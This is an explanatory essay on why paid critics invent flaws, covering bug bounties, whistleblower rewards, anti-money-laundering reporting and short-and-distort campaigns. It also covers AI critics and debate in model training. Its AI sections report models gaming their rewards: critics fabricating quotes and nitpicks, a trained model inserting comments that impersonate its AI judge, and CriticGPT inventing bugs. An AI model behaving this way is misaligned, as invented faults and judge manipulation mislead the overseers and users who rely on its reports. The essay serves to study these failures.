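# Fabricated flaws and false accusations: when critics are paid to find problems

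## What is a fabricated flaw, and why do paid critics produce them?

A fabricated flaw is a fault that does not exist but that a critic reports because doing so earns a reward. Suppose a company pays a reviewer $50 for every error she finds in its 90-page annual report, and doesn't ask for the money back if an error turns out not to exist. If the report contains no errors and she says so, she earns nothing for reading it. If she falsely claims that the depreciation figure on page 12 does not match the one on page 40, she earns $50, as long as the manager who receives her list believes her or has no time to check.

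Many institutions work on similar terms. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, publish accusations against companies. Plaintiffs sue for damages, some whistleblowers collect a share of the fines that follow their reports, and software firms pay bounties to people who report security bugs. AI developers train models to find fault with the output of other models. Each arrangement has a critic, a person or AI model that has the task of reporting flaws in someone else's claim, work or conduct, or profits from doing so. Each also has a judge, which decides whether a reported flaw is real. The judge may be a court, a market, a software maintainer, a human rater or another AI model. The reviewer in the example has no stake, meaning nothing of value to lose if the reported flaw proves false.

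A false alarm is any report of a flaw in something sound, honest or not. A miss is a real flaw that the critic fails to report or fails to convince the judge of. A critic can be good at avoiding only one of these errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models as reviewers of computer-chip designs, found that the models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It called false rejection the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

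Researchers often write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and the meaning depends on what they count as positive. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a false positive is a flag that a panel of adjudicators judged clearly false. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), "positive" means the code is correct, so rejecting correct code is a false negative.

### Four kinds of false report

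The simplest kind of fabricated flaw is an invented fact, where the critic asserts something specific and untrue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems in front of an AI judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely fabricated direct quotes or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Anyone can refute a fabricated quote by comparing it with the original, so the tactic works only if the judge doesn't check.

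A critic can also present a real but trivial fault as a serious one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* lists the "performance nitpick" among the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, in which the model treats speed as a hard requirement although the task never mentioned it. The code may really be slow, so inspecting it doesn't settle the matter, and the judge also has to decide how important the fault is.

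Some fabricated flaws are insinuations too vague to refute. If a reviewer writes that a company's accounts "raise serious questions" but cites no page or figure, the company has nothing to correct. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that their critic model used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A judge can refuse to consider reports that lack specifics, but will then miss some real faults that first appear as vague suspicions.

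Lastly, an honest mistake is a false alarm but not a fabricated flaw, because the critic would have reported it without any reward. The two can look the same to a reader. In one transcript in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer model rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem about counting circles. It argued that the count must be smaller because of the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of any triangle. The argument was plausible but wrong, and the model under review changed its answer to 7.

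Agreement among critics does not rule out a mistake of this sort. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to attack the claim, unanimously endorsing a nonexistent security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL. The paper attributes this to developers optimising language models for plausibility rather than correctness. If so, honest mistakes and fabrications are hard to distinguish in a model, because the same training pressure can cause both. Experiments can count false alarms fairly well, but it is much harder to establish how many the critic raised to earn the reward.

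### Why people set critics against makers

People accept this risk because a flaw is often easier to check than a whole work. A claim that a program is correct covers every possible input, but a critic can show that it is broken by giving the judge one input that crashes it. Finding the flaw may also be easier than producing the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in OpenAI's experience with automated code review, writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few targeted guesses and checks.

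In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base a method of supervising AI on this difference. They illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have compared all possible holidays, but can follow each short objection. Bob's reply shows that an objection can itself have a flaw, which someone has to point out. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

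Without a critic, the judge has little protection against a maker that argues for a wrong answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a strong model chose an answer and argued for it to a weaker AI judge that could ask questions. The judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. Training can teach the maker to exploit such a judge. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model rewarded for satisfying an AI judge began inserting comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

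A critic gives the judge evidence against the maker, but it is also a second party with a reason to deceive. How much this matters depends on how the judge handles objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic tasks with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In three pairings the critic helped, reducing the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, and they checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken.

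### How AI critics and debaters supervise models

Developers improve a language model partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score mathematics with known answers, but for most other work somebody has to judge quality, and human judges are slow. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, one attempt at a long task can now take millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next ones, in which case the judge will often be weaker than the model it judges.

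One way to help the judge is to train a critic, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did at OpenAI with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and the researchers trained the critic to score well with that second model. The researchers told contractors to favour accurate critiques and mark down nitpicks. But the critic's reward was a prediction of a rater's judgement, which can be high when the bug is imaginary and the rater does not notice. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also produced more nitpicks and invented bugs.

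Such critics are now in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues reported that an AI reviewer checked every code change proposed inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

Debate is a method of supervising AI in which models argue opposing sides, or one proposes and another criticises, before a weaker judge. In the version Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, one model plays both roles. It solves a mathematics problem as Alice, then criticises the solution as Bob. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets the remaining 0.25. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the argument.

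The method has helped in some experiments. Alice reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic her accuracy did not collapse as training went on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and some settings left them less accurate after the debate. A separate formal theory addresses whether honest debaters should win in principle.

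### How a model learns to invent flaws without meaning to

Bob's reward can lead him to invent flaws without any plan to deceive. Suppose Alice's solution is correct. If Bob concedes, all eight votes go to Alice and he gets nothing. If he complains that the problem did not specify whether the numbers are real or complex, he may win two of the eight votes, for a reward of 0.25. Training then makes such complaints slightly more likely and concessions slightly less likely, and it repeats this over a great many problems.

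This is close to what happened. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. Another told him to present the strongest case against Alice. Kenton and colleagues found that both versions led to the same adversarial nitpicking. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this partly acceptable. They liken Bob to a defence attorney and say that he "may lie", since only Alice's answer is kept. That reasoning does not apply to code review or bug reports, where people use the list of flaws itself.

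In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposed answer, and it did not fabricate objections to correct ones. However, they did not train their critics, so the result applies only to models that had not yet been rewarded for finding problems.

A critic can also learn to invent flaws when its reward depends on giving the right grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Apart from a check on format, the reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's grade and an expert's. If the expert graded a proof 0.5 because of a gap in its third step, a model that also graded it 0.5 but cited an imaginary error in the fifth step would still receive the full reward of 1, because the reward didn't depend on whether the cited error was real. The researchers responded with meta-verification,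 a second step that checks only whether the flaws a critic named exist and justify its grade.

Kalai and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 about why language models state falsehoods in general. According to the summary in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, so guessing is the best policy even for a model that has no basis for an answer. For a critic, reporting that it found nothing is the equivalent of admitting ignorance. If that report earns no credit, the critic loses nothing by guessing at a flaw and is sometimes rewarded for it.

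### Precision and the base rate

A judge who accepts some false reports needs to know how far to trust the ones that got through. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and the same measure applies to the reports that remain after the judge has examined them. It depends on three quantities:

- b, the base rate: the share of reports reaching the judge that are true before the judge examines them
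- s: the chance that the judge accepts a true report
- f: the chance that the judge accepts a false report

True reports that the judge accepts make up a share bs of the total, and false reports that the judge accepts make up (1 − b)f. The precision of the accepted reports is therefore:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If 100 of 1,000 reports are true, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the judge accepts 90 of the true reports and 18 of the 900 false ones. Precision is 90/108, or about 83%. The judge accepts only one in fifty false reports, but one in six accepted reports is false because false reports outnumber true ones nine to one.

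Fabrication lowers precision in two ways. Critics who learn what the judge tends to believe will raise f. If f rises from 0.02 to 0.1 in this example, the judge accepts 90 false reports along with the 90 true ones, and precision falls to 50%. Critics also lower b by sending in more false reports, and how many they send depends on how much a false report can earn.

Precision can be very low even when nobody profits from a false report. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe the AI evaluators that the company MagicSchool uses to look for failures in its products for schools. On a test set of 2,482 synthetic cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real, a precision of 0.6%. Flags can be mostly false when faults are rare. If one response in 1,000 is faulty, an evaluator that catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of sound responses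 will raise about ten false flags for each true one. The team rewrote the criteria so that only clear cases counted as failures, chose a judge model for each task, and for most tasks required several runs to agree. The revised evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real.

Raising precision often lowers recall, the share of real flaws that are reported. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The right balance depends on how much each outcome helps or hurts. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit is positive: the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the human effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For a reviewer that programmers use every day, they accepted a modest loss of recall, because people stop reading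 a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks during training, they favor recall and accept over-sensitive critics.

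## When does inventing a flaw pay better than finding one?

Suppose that a fabricated report costs a critic an amount c to write. The judge believes it with probability f, in which case the critic collects a reward R. Otherwise the judge exposes it and the critic loses a penalty P. On average the critic gains fR and loses (1 − f)P, so fabrication is profitable when:

fR − (1 − f)P > c

Suppose a software company pays R = $500 for each bug, charges nothing for a false report (P = 0) and wrongly accepts one false report in fifty (f = 0.02). A fabricated report then earns $10 on average. If writing a convincing one takes $20 worth of work, the fabricator loses an average of $10 per report. If a language model writes it for $1, the fabricator makes an average of $9. A penalty of about $9.20 would remove that profit, since it would apply to the 98% of fabricated reports that are rejected.

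Whether inventing flaws pays better also depends on how hard real ones are to find. Suppose an honest researcher spends $300 worth of time on each real bug and the company accepts nine in ten true reports. She earns $450 on average and keeps $150. A fabricated report brings a profit of only $9, but seventeen of them bring $153. Someone without the skill to find real bugs can only invent flaws or earn nothing. The $9.20 penalty would cost the honest researcher about 92 cents per report, because the company wrongly rejects one in ten of hers, and it would cost her more if the company rejected true reports more often.

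The same incentive affects critics who don't lie but don't check either. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled bug hunters who divide their time between looking for possible bugs and confirming them. Suppose a hunter's scanning software lists 100 possible bugs, of which 20 are real. If he reports all 100, he collects 20 bounties. If he spends a week checking the list and reports only the real ones, he collects the same 20 bounties but loses a week. Laszka and colleagues proved that hunters in this position spend no time checking. They cite a figure from the bounty platform HackerOne that 54% of its submissions were invalid before it began to act against them in 2015.

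### What cheap reports do to the judge

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 100 were true, and the judge accepted 90 of those along with 18 false ones, for a precision of 83%. Now suppose fabricators send in 9,000 more false reports. The judge is as accurate as before and accepts one in fifty of these too, or 180. That brings the total to 90 true reports and 198 false ones, and precision falls to 31%.

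Triage, the first sorting of reports, has grown tenfold, from 500 hours to 5,000 if each report takes half an hour. At $500 a bug, the company's bounty payments rise from $54,000 to $144,000. The extra $90,000 goes to the fabricators, who spent only $9,000 writing their reports.

To get precision back to 83%, the judge would have to accept only one in every 550 false reports without rejecting any more true ones. Fabricating reports at $1 each would then lose money, because each would earn about 91 cents on average, but a fabricator who could write them for 50 cents each would still make a profit.

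The profit condition doesn't include the judge's effort, so a fabricator has no reason to consider it. Bram Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, argues that this mattered little when people wrote reports by hand. Thinking up a possible attack took much more effort than checking it, so few people sent in a report that had a 1% chance of being right. Now that writing takes little effort, such reports are worth sending. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty programmes reject reports, describes software maintainers spending hours disproving credible-sounding claims written by AI.

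### When the fabricator gets paid

Fabricating bugs for a bounty would be pointless if the judge never believed a false report. However, some fabricators can profit without a final verdict in their favour. For example, a short seller might borrow 100,000 shares, sell them at $20 each, and then publish a false accusation of fraud. If the price falls to $17, she can buy the shares back and return them, making $300,000 before costs. She would already have that money if investigators cleared the company a month later and the price recovered.

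| What triggers the payment | Example | Does fabrication still pay if the judge is always right in the end? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts the report | Bug bounty | No |
| Other people believe it for a while | Short sale | Yes, if the critic can take the profit before the truth comes out |
| The target wants to avoid the cost of a dispute | Settlement of a lawsuit | Yes, if settling is cheaper than winning |
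| Someone postpones a decision | Complaint by an employee who expects dismissal | Yes, for as long as the case lasts |
| A rater approves of the report | AI critic in training | Yes, if the correct verdict comes after the reward |

A company that is certain to win in court may still pay a plaintiff $50,000 to settle if its defence would cost $80,000. Better judges don't help the company much unless they also make the case cheaper to defend or order the plaintiff to repay the company's legal costs.

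An invented complaint can pay even if the authorities reject it, because it can delay dismissal. An employee on $5,000 a month who expects to lose her job would gain $40,000 from a complaint that protected her for eight months. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite a study of New York City's administration which reported that some poorly performing employees filed whistleblower claims for this reason. They also note that many laws protect employees even when a reasonable claim turns out to be wrong.

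An AI critic is rewarded with a score during training. If a rater believes a report of an imaginary bug, training has already made similar reports more likely by the time anyone finds out. A rater who was always right when scoring would remove this incentive, but only if the score depended on whether the reported flaw was real. The reward that Shao and colleagues first used did not depend on this.

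A penalty after the verdict can still deter any of the human critics in the table if someone can identify them and make them pay. The penalty has to be larger than the profit they have already taken.

### Balancing rewards and penalties

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model how the target and the critic both respond to these incentives. A firm decides whether to commit fraud, and an employee who sees what it did can file a case or stay silent. If he files, he receives a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a sanction if it doesn't. The court sometimes convicts an innocent firm and sometimes acquits a guilty one.

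Filing costs nothing in the basic model, so a false claim pays under the profit condition with c = 0. Rearranged, the condition is:

f / (1 − f) > P / R

The left side is the odds that a false claim succeeds, and the right side is the sanction divided by the reward. Suppose that the court convicts 10% of innocent firms and 70% of guilty ones. The odds are then 1 to 9 for a false claim and 7 to 3 for a true one. With a reward of $1 million, the employee's behaviour depends on the sanction as follows:

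- Below about $111,000, he files a case whether or not the firm is guilty.
- Between $111,000 and $2.33 million, he files only if the firm is guilty.
- Above $2.33 million, he never files, and the firm always commits fraud.

A sanction equal to the reward deters fabricated claims without deterring true ones, as long as the court decides both kinds of case correctly more than half the time. But few employees could pay a $1 million sanction, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for fabricated claims.

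Setting the reward and the sanction is harder if the firm can retaliate. An employee who would lose $300,000 in future earnings needs a larger reward before he will report anything. The simple rule then becomes a reward equal to the sanction plus twice the loss from retaliation, so a $400,000 sanction requires a $1 million reward. In practice, acquitting the firm also doesn't convict the accuser, who faces a separate trial for lying. If that trial convicts only 70% of liars, the lowest sanction that deters false claims in the example without retaliation rises from $111,000 to about $159,000.

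Courts could also demand stronger evidence from people who stand to gain from a conviction, but that makes true claims fail more often too. If a stricter standard reduces convictions of innocent firms from 10% to 2% and of guilty firms from 70% to 55%, the highest sanction that true claimants will risk falls from $2.33 million to $1.22 million. A programme with a $1.5 million sanction, which worked under the old standard, would then receive no reports. Greater accuracy avoids this problem because it makes false claims less likely to succeed and true ones more likely to.

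An employee may also threaten the firm privately instead of filing a case. In an extension of the model, an innocent firm will pay him up to the fine it faces multiplied by the chance of a wrongful conviction. With a fine of $10 million and a 10% chance, that is $1 million. This maximum payment differs from the settlement in the table only because the model leaves out the cost of a defence. The threat would be worthless if courts never convicted innocent firms. A firm could also refuse to pay if it knew that the employee would lose money by filing.

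Buccirossi and colleagues say that fraudulent claims have not been a major problem for several American reward programmes. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide a more direct test in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They studied appeals-court decisions that made whistleblowing more lucrative under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government. The number of lawsuits rose after these decisions, as did the share that the government joined and the share that settled. If higher rewards had mainly attracted fabricators, the government should have joined a smaller share. The rise in settlements is weaker evidence, since innocent defendants settle too.

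### Why more false reports can call for a higher reward

False accusations reduce the benefit of behaving well. In the example with a $10 million fine, a firm that commits fraud expects to pay $7 million if its employee reports it. If he reports only guilty firms, an honest firm pays nothing. If he files a case whatever the firm does, an honest firm expects to pay $1 million, so honesty saves it only $6 million. A firm that could make $6.5 million from fraud would therefore stay honest if he reports only guilty firms, but commit fraud if he always files a case.

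In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Givati models a setting where whistleblowers suffer personally for reporting and rewards may encourage false reports. He finds that as the risk of false reports grows, the best reward for a government to offer sometimes rises and sometimes falls. In a later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), he argues that rewards should be higher when a false report is more likely to succeed.

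He reasons that a higher reward increases true reports more than false ones. Suppose lying carries no sanction and employees' personal costs of reporting are spread evenly between zero and $2 million. A true report succeeds 70% of the time and a false one 10%. With a $1 million reward, a true report is worth $700,000 on average, enough to persuade 35% of employees to make one. A false report is worth $100,000, enough to persuade 5%. A guilty firm's chance of conviction is therefore 24.5% and an innocent firm's is 0.5%, a gap of 24 percentage points.

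If false reports start to succeed 30% of the time, 15% of employees are willing to make one, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. Raising the reward to $1.2 million restores deterrence by widening the gap to 24 points, but 18% of employees would then accuse an innocent firm, up from 5% at the start.

Buccirossi and colleagues point out that Givati's model does not let courts discover and punish a fraudulent report, or change their standard of proof in response to rewards. Where sanctions are available, raising them deters false claims directly, so Givati's advice applies best where sanctions are weak. Givati also found that rewarding whistleblowers enforces the law better than employing police if the risk of false reports is small enough.

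### Crying wolf without lying

Reports can lose their value even when every critic is honest. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied American banks, which have to tell the government about transfers that might be money laundering. If the government prosecutes a launderer whose transfer a bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

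In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and get an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether the transfer is laundering. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether a report exists, and decides how hard to investigate. Suppose that 10% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and about 1 in 82 after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, a report raises the government's estimate from 10% to 50%. If it reports every transfer, the estimate stays at 10%, the same as if it reported none.

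A large enough fine will lead the bank to report everything. If a report costs $100 in staff time and the government has a one in ten chance of uncovering laundering in an unreported transfer, a bank that ignores a low signal has a 1 in 820 chance of a fine. Reporting is then cheaper once the fine exceeds $82,000. If software reduces the cost of a report to $10, a fine of $8,200 is enough. Avoiding the fine acts as the bank's reward, and cheaper reports have the same effect on the bank as on a fabricator.

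Takáts found that as fines increase, prosecutions first rise, then fall back to their level with no fines. He calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. Society is worse off with very high fines than with none, because banks still pay for monitoring and reports that the government cannot use. He recommends lower fines and, in some cases, a fee for each report. In the example, a fee is necessary if monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as reporting, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would then also make it report everything.

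American figures up to 2004 fit this account. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions declined after a peak in 1999. These trends don't establish the cause, since prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

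*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. So pressure to report doesn't always make banks cry wolf. The result is compatible with Takáts's model if the pressure on Italian banks was still moderate.

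### How disbelief protects the guilty

False reports do a second kind of harm when the judge learns to discount accusations in general. Suppose the software company receives 10,000 reports but can still examine only 1,000, which it picks at random. It will examine about ten of the 100 true reports and accept about nine, where it used to accept 90, leaving the other 91 bugs in the software.

Honest researchers will probably give up before fabricators do. A true report now earns $45 on average, so a researcher who spends $300 finding a bug loses $255. A fabricated report costs $1 to write and earns $1, so the fabricator breaks even. As honest researchers leave, the share of true reports falls further, and the company has even more reason to ignore the reports it receives.

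Rules against spam can also drive out expert researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models researchers and criminals racing to find the same serious bugs. Bounty platforms may require researchers to pay a deposit or demonstrate that an attack works, but criminals don't use the platforms, so they face neither requirement. In one calculation, such rules reduced the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. When examining reports cost the software company nothing, the rules raised its total costs by 9%, because criminals found more bugs first. The rules saved the company money only when the cost of examining reports was high enough.

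Oyama and colleagues' model probably understates the benefit of such rules, because it includes no fabricators and assumes that the number of reports depends on how hard experts search. A rule that mainly kept out people who never searched would reduce triage work without losing as many real bugs.

Accusations can become uninformative even without a reward. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) considers, for example, an employer who could mistreat either of two employees. Each employee fears retaliation, especially if an accusation fails, and may have private reasons for wanting the employer convicted or acquitted. The judge convicts if it is likely enough that the employer committed at least one offence. Pei and Strulovici show that if the punishment is severe, the judge will convict only when both employees accuse the employer.

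The employer can then commit one offence fairly safely, but not two. An employee who has suffered an offence infers that her colleague probably hasn't, and that she would be the only one accusing the employer. An employee who hasn't suffered one thinks her colleague is more likely to have a real offence to report, which makes a false accusation less risky. Accusations therefore become poor evidence, and the employer offends often. Adding more witnesses makes the problem worse. If the judge instead considers each charge separately, accusations are strong evidence, and offences become rare as the punishment grows.

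Mechtenberg and colleagues tested the effect of doubt in a laboratory experiment where participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. In one version, employees who filed a report could not be dismissed, which gave unproductive employees a reason to make baseless claims. As expected, this protection led to more reports of real misbehaviour. But prosecutors responded to reports less often than without protection, and employers were rarely any more deterred from misbehaving.

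Roider, Muehlheusser and Mechtenberg warned in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, a 2017 version of the same study, that fraudulent claims weaken prosecutors' incentives. After further versions of the experiment, they concluded in 2020 that baseless claims could not fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance. Some of the prosecutors' distrust was therefore out of proportion to the number of false reports.

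## Do short sellers profit from false reports?

The short seller in the earlier example made $300,000 because the 100,000 shares she had borrowed and sold at $20 fell to $17. If the price had risen to $30, she would have lost $1 million. Her potential loss was unlimited, because a share price can keep rising.

A short seller can make the same bet with a limited loss by buying put options, which give her the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If she pays 50 cents a share for the right to sell 100,000 shares at $20, she can lose only that $50,000. If the price falls to $17, she can buy the shares at $17 and sell them at $20, for a profit of $250,000 after the cost of the options. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises.

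Many short sellers say nothing about their bets. Activist short sellers publish reports that criticise the company, hoping that other investors will sell. In a "short and distort" campaign, the report is false or misleading:

1. The critic sells the shares short or buys put options.
2. He publishes the report, and the price falls.
3. He closes his position during the fall. For a short sale this means buying the shares back, which traders call covering.
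4. The price recovers, and the investors who sold during the fall bear the loss.

Honest activist short sellers also take a position before publishing and often close it soon afterwards, so trading records alone can't show that a campaign was dishonest. Someone has to check the report itself, which takes far longer than looking up a price.

### Price falls that reverse

In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) looked for signs of such campaigns on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about companies, often under a pen name. He collected 14,730 articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended betting against a company. He left out articles published within a week of another about the same company, and articles about companies worth less than $2 billion, whose share prices he thought would react too slowly. Three paid workers checked each author's profile, and Mitts counted an author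 as pseudonymous only if all three agreed that the profile didn't identify anyone.

He then matched 1,720 pseudonymous attacks with attacks published under real names. The matched companies were similar in size, profit, debts, industry and volatility, and the articles came out in similar years and at similar times of day. Without this comparison, a fall and rebound might only reflect the kind of company that attracts critics.

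Mitts found that share prices fell by about 1% on average after both kinds of attack, relative to what the wider market's movement would predict. Targets of pseudonymous attacks were down 1.06% after two days and 0.73% by the fifth day, so they had recovered about a third of the loss.

Mitts also tested whether bigger falls led to bigger rebounds. Among attacks followed by a price fall, each extra percentage point of decline was associated with a later return about 0.2 points higher for pseudonymous attacks than for real-name ones. His estimates imply that each extra point was associated with a further fall of about 0.14 points after real-name attacks and a recovery of about 0.05 points after pseudonymous ones. Most of the gap therefore came from real-name attacks, so the result may reflect their lasting effect as much as rebounds from pseudonymous attacks.

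Mitts found a clue about intent in the options market, where he compared the number of outstanding puts and calls on each target. On the day of a pseudonymous attack, calls were about 7% scarcer relative to puts than expected from the matched attacks and earlier days. From the second to the fifth day, when prices were recovering, calls were about 8% more plentiful. The figures for outstanding options lag by a day, so someone had bought the extra puts the day before the article appeared. Mitts could not identify the buyers, but he argued that only the author, people the author had tipped off, or possibly the website's staff knew that an article was coming.

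He put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. This is how much more investors who sold shares from the day of publication to the fourth day after it would have received at the fifth day's price. If investors sold a million shares at $19 and the price on the fifth day was $20, that added $1 million. The total is a transfer from sellers to buyers, most of whom had nothing to do with the article, so it doesn't measure what the authors earned. Because it uses actual share prices, it also counts an ordinary rise in the whole market during those days as mispricing.

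### Disposable identities

Investors should learn to ignore an author whose reports keep proving wrong. Mitts explains why they might not, using a model that Benabou and Laroque published in 1992. In the model, investors judge an author by three quantities:

- ρ: the chance, in their estimation, that the author is honest
- p: the chance that the author's private information is right
- q: the chance that a dishonest author reports what that information shows

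The chance that a report is right is then:

π = ρp + (1 − ρ)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If the report turns out to be wrong, investors lower their estimate of the probability that the author is honest from ρ to (1 − p)ρ / (1 − π).

Suppose a share is equally likely to prove worth $100 or nothing, so it trades at $50. Let p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. A negative report then has a 70% chance of being right, so the price falls to $30. If the company turns out to be sound, investors lower their estimate of the chance that the author is honest from 50% to 17%. The author's next attack, on a similar share, lowers its price only to $43. If that report is also wrong, a third such attack lowers the price only to about $48. But if the author adopts a new pen name and investors again assume a 50% chance of honesty, the next attack lowers the price to $30.

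Mitts says that honest authors also have reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's rules or the cost of defending a lawsuit over a true report, so investors don't dismiss every new pen name. In his data, 182 articles by first-time authors preceded a share price fall of more than 3%.

Mitts's other results fit the model. Reversals were concentrated among authors who had no history or whose earlier attacks had mostly not reversed. The market reacted less to authors with a record of reversals, and pseudonymous authors were especially likely to stop publishing once the market stopped reacting. However, real-name authors who had lost their credibility also stopped. Authors may give up when nobody is listening, so disappearance alone does not show that they came back under another name. Mitts also reported some similarities in writing style between pseudonyms, which are more direct evidence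 of switching.

### A short seller's objections

In *Distorting the Shorts*, a paper filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Carson Block (2022) disputed nearly all of this. Block runs Muddy Waters, an activist short-selling firm, so he had an interest in discrediting the study. He also accused Mitts of a conflict of interest, since Mitts works as a paid consultant for companies that short sellers have attacked. Mitts's paper disclosed that he consulted on such matters.

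Seeking Alpha generally requires authors to state whether they hold a position in the company. Block found that only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles (20.9%) disclosed a short position. Prices did not rebound after those 359 articles, and there was no unusual buying of puts beforehand. Mitts replied in the *New York Times* that the other authors could be lying. That is possible, but his study would then depend on undisclosed trades that nobody has linked to an author.

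Block's most damaging objection concerns earnings announcements, when prices and options trading are often volatile anyway. Mitts had matched articles on many characteristics, but not on their timing relative to these announcements. Block split the articles without a disclosed short position by that timing. The fall and rebound were clear in the 402 that appeared within ten days of an announcement. In the other 959, the average fall was only 0.27%, which was not statistically significant.

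Block also found that the rebound disappeared when he included companies worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and he suspected that Mitts had chosen the $2 billion cutoff to produce a result. But the pattern became sharper when Block raised the cutoff further, which would be unexpected if the result depended on that one choice. The sharper pattern could fit Mitts's argument that large companies' prices correct faster, or Block's view that large companies attract more trading around earnings.

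He was less convincing on the $20.1 billion, which he dismissed as 0.02% of the companies' combined market value. That comparison includes shares that nobody sold, and it counts each company once for every article about it, so Apple is counted 35 times.

The two also disagree about the study's main example. In November 2016 an author called SkyTides published an article about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps. SkyTides claimed to have evidence of "yet another whistleblower payoff", but had inferred a settlement from the fact that a court had sealed documents in a former employee's lawsuit. Insulet's shares fell 7% in three days and were back near their old price two trading days later. Mitts saw signs of manipulation in the options market.

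Block pointed out that this was SkyTides' second article about Insulet, and that the shares had risen 5.6% on the day of the first. Ten comparable companies also fell by an average of about 5% over the same three days. SkyTides gave Block part of a tax form showing a profit of $1,369.91 on Insulet puts it had bought before the first article. If the form is complete, SkyTides did not make the trades that Mitts found suspicious. The form doesn't strengthen the inference about a payoff.

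### What a rebound can prove

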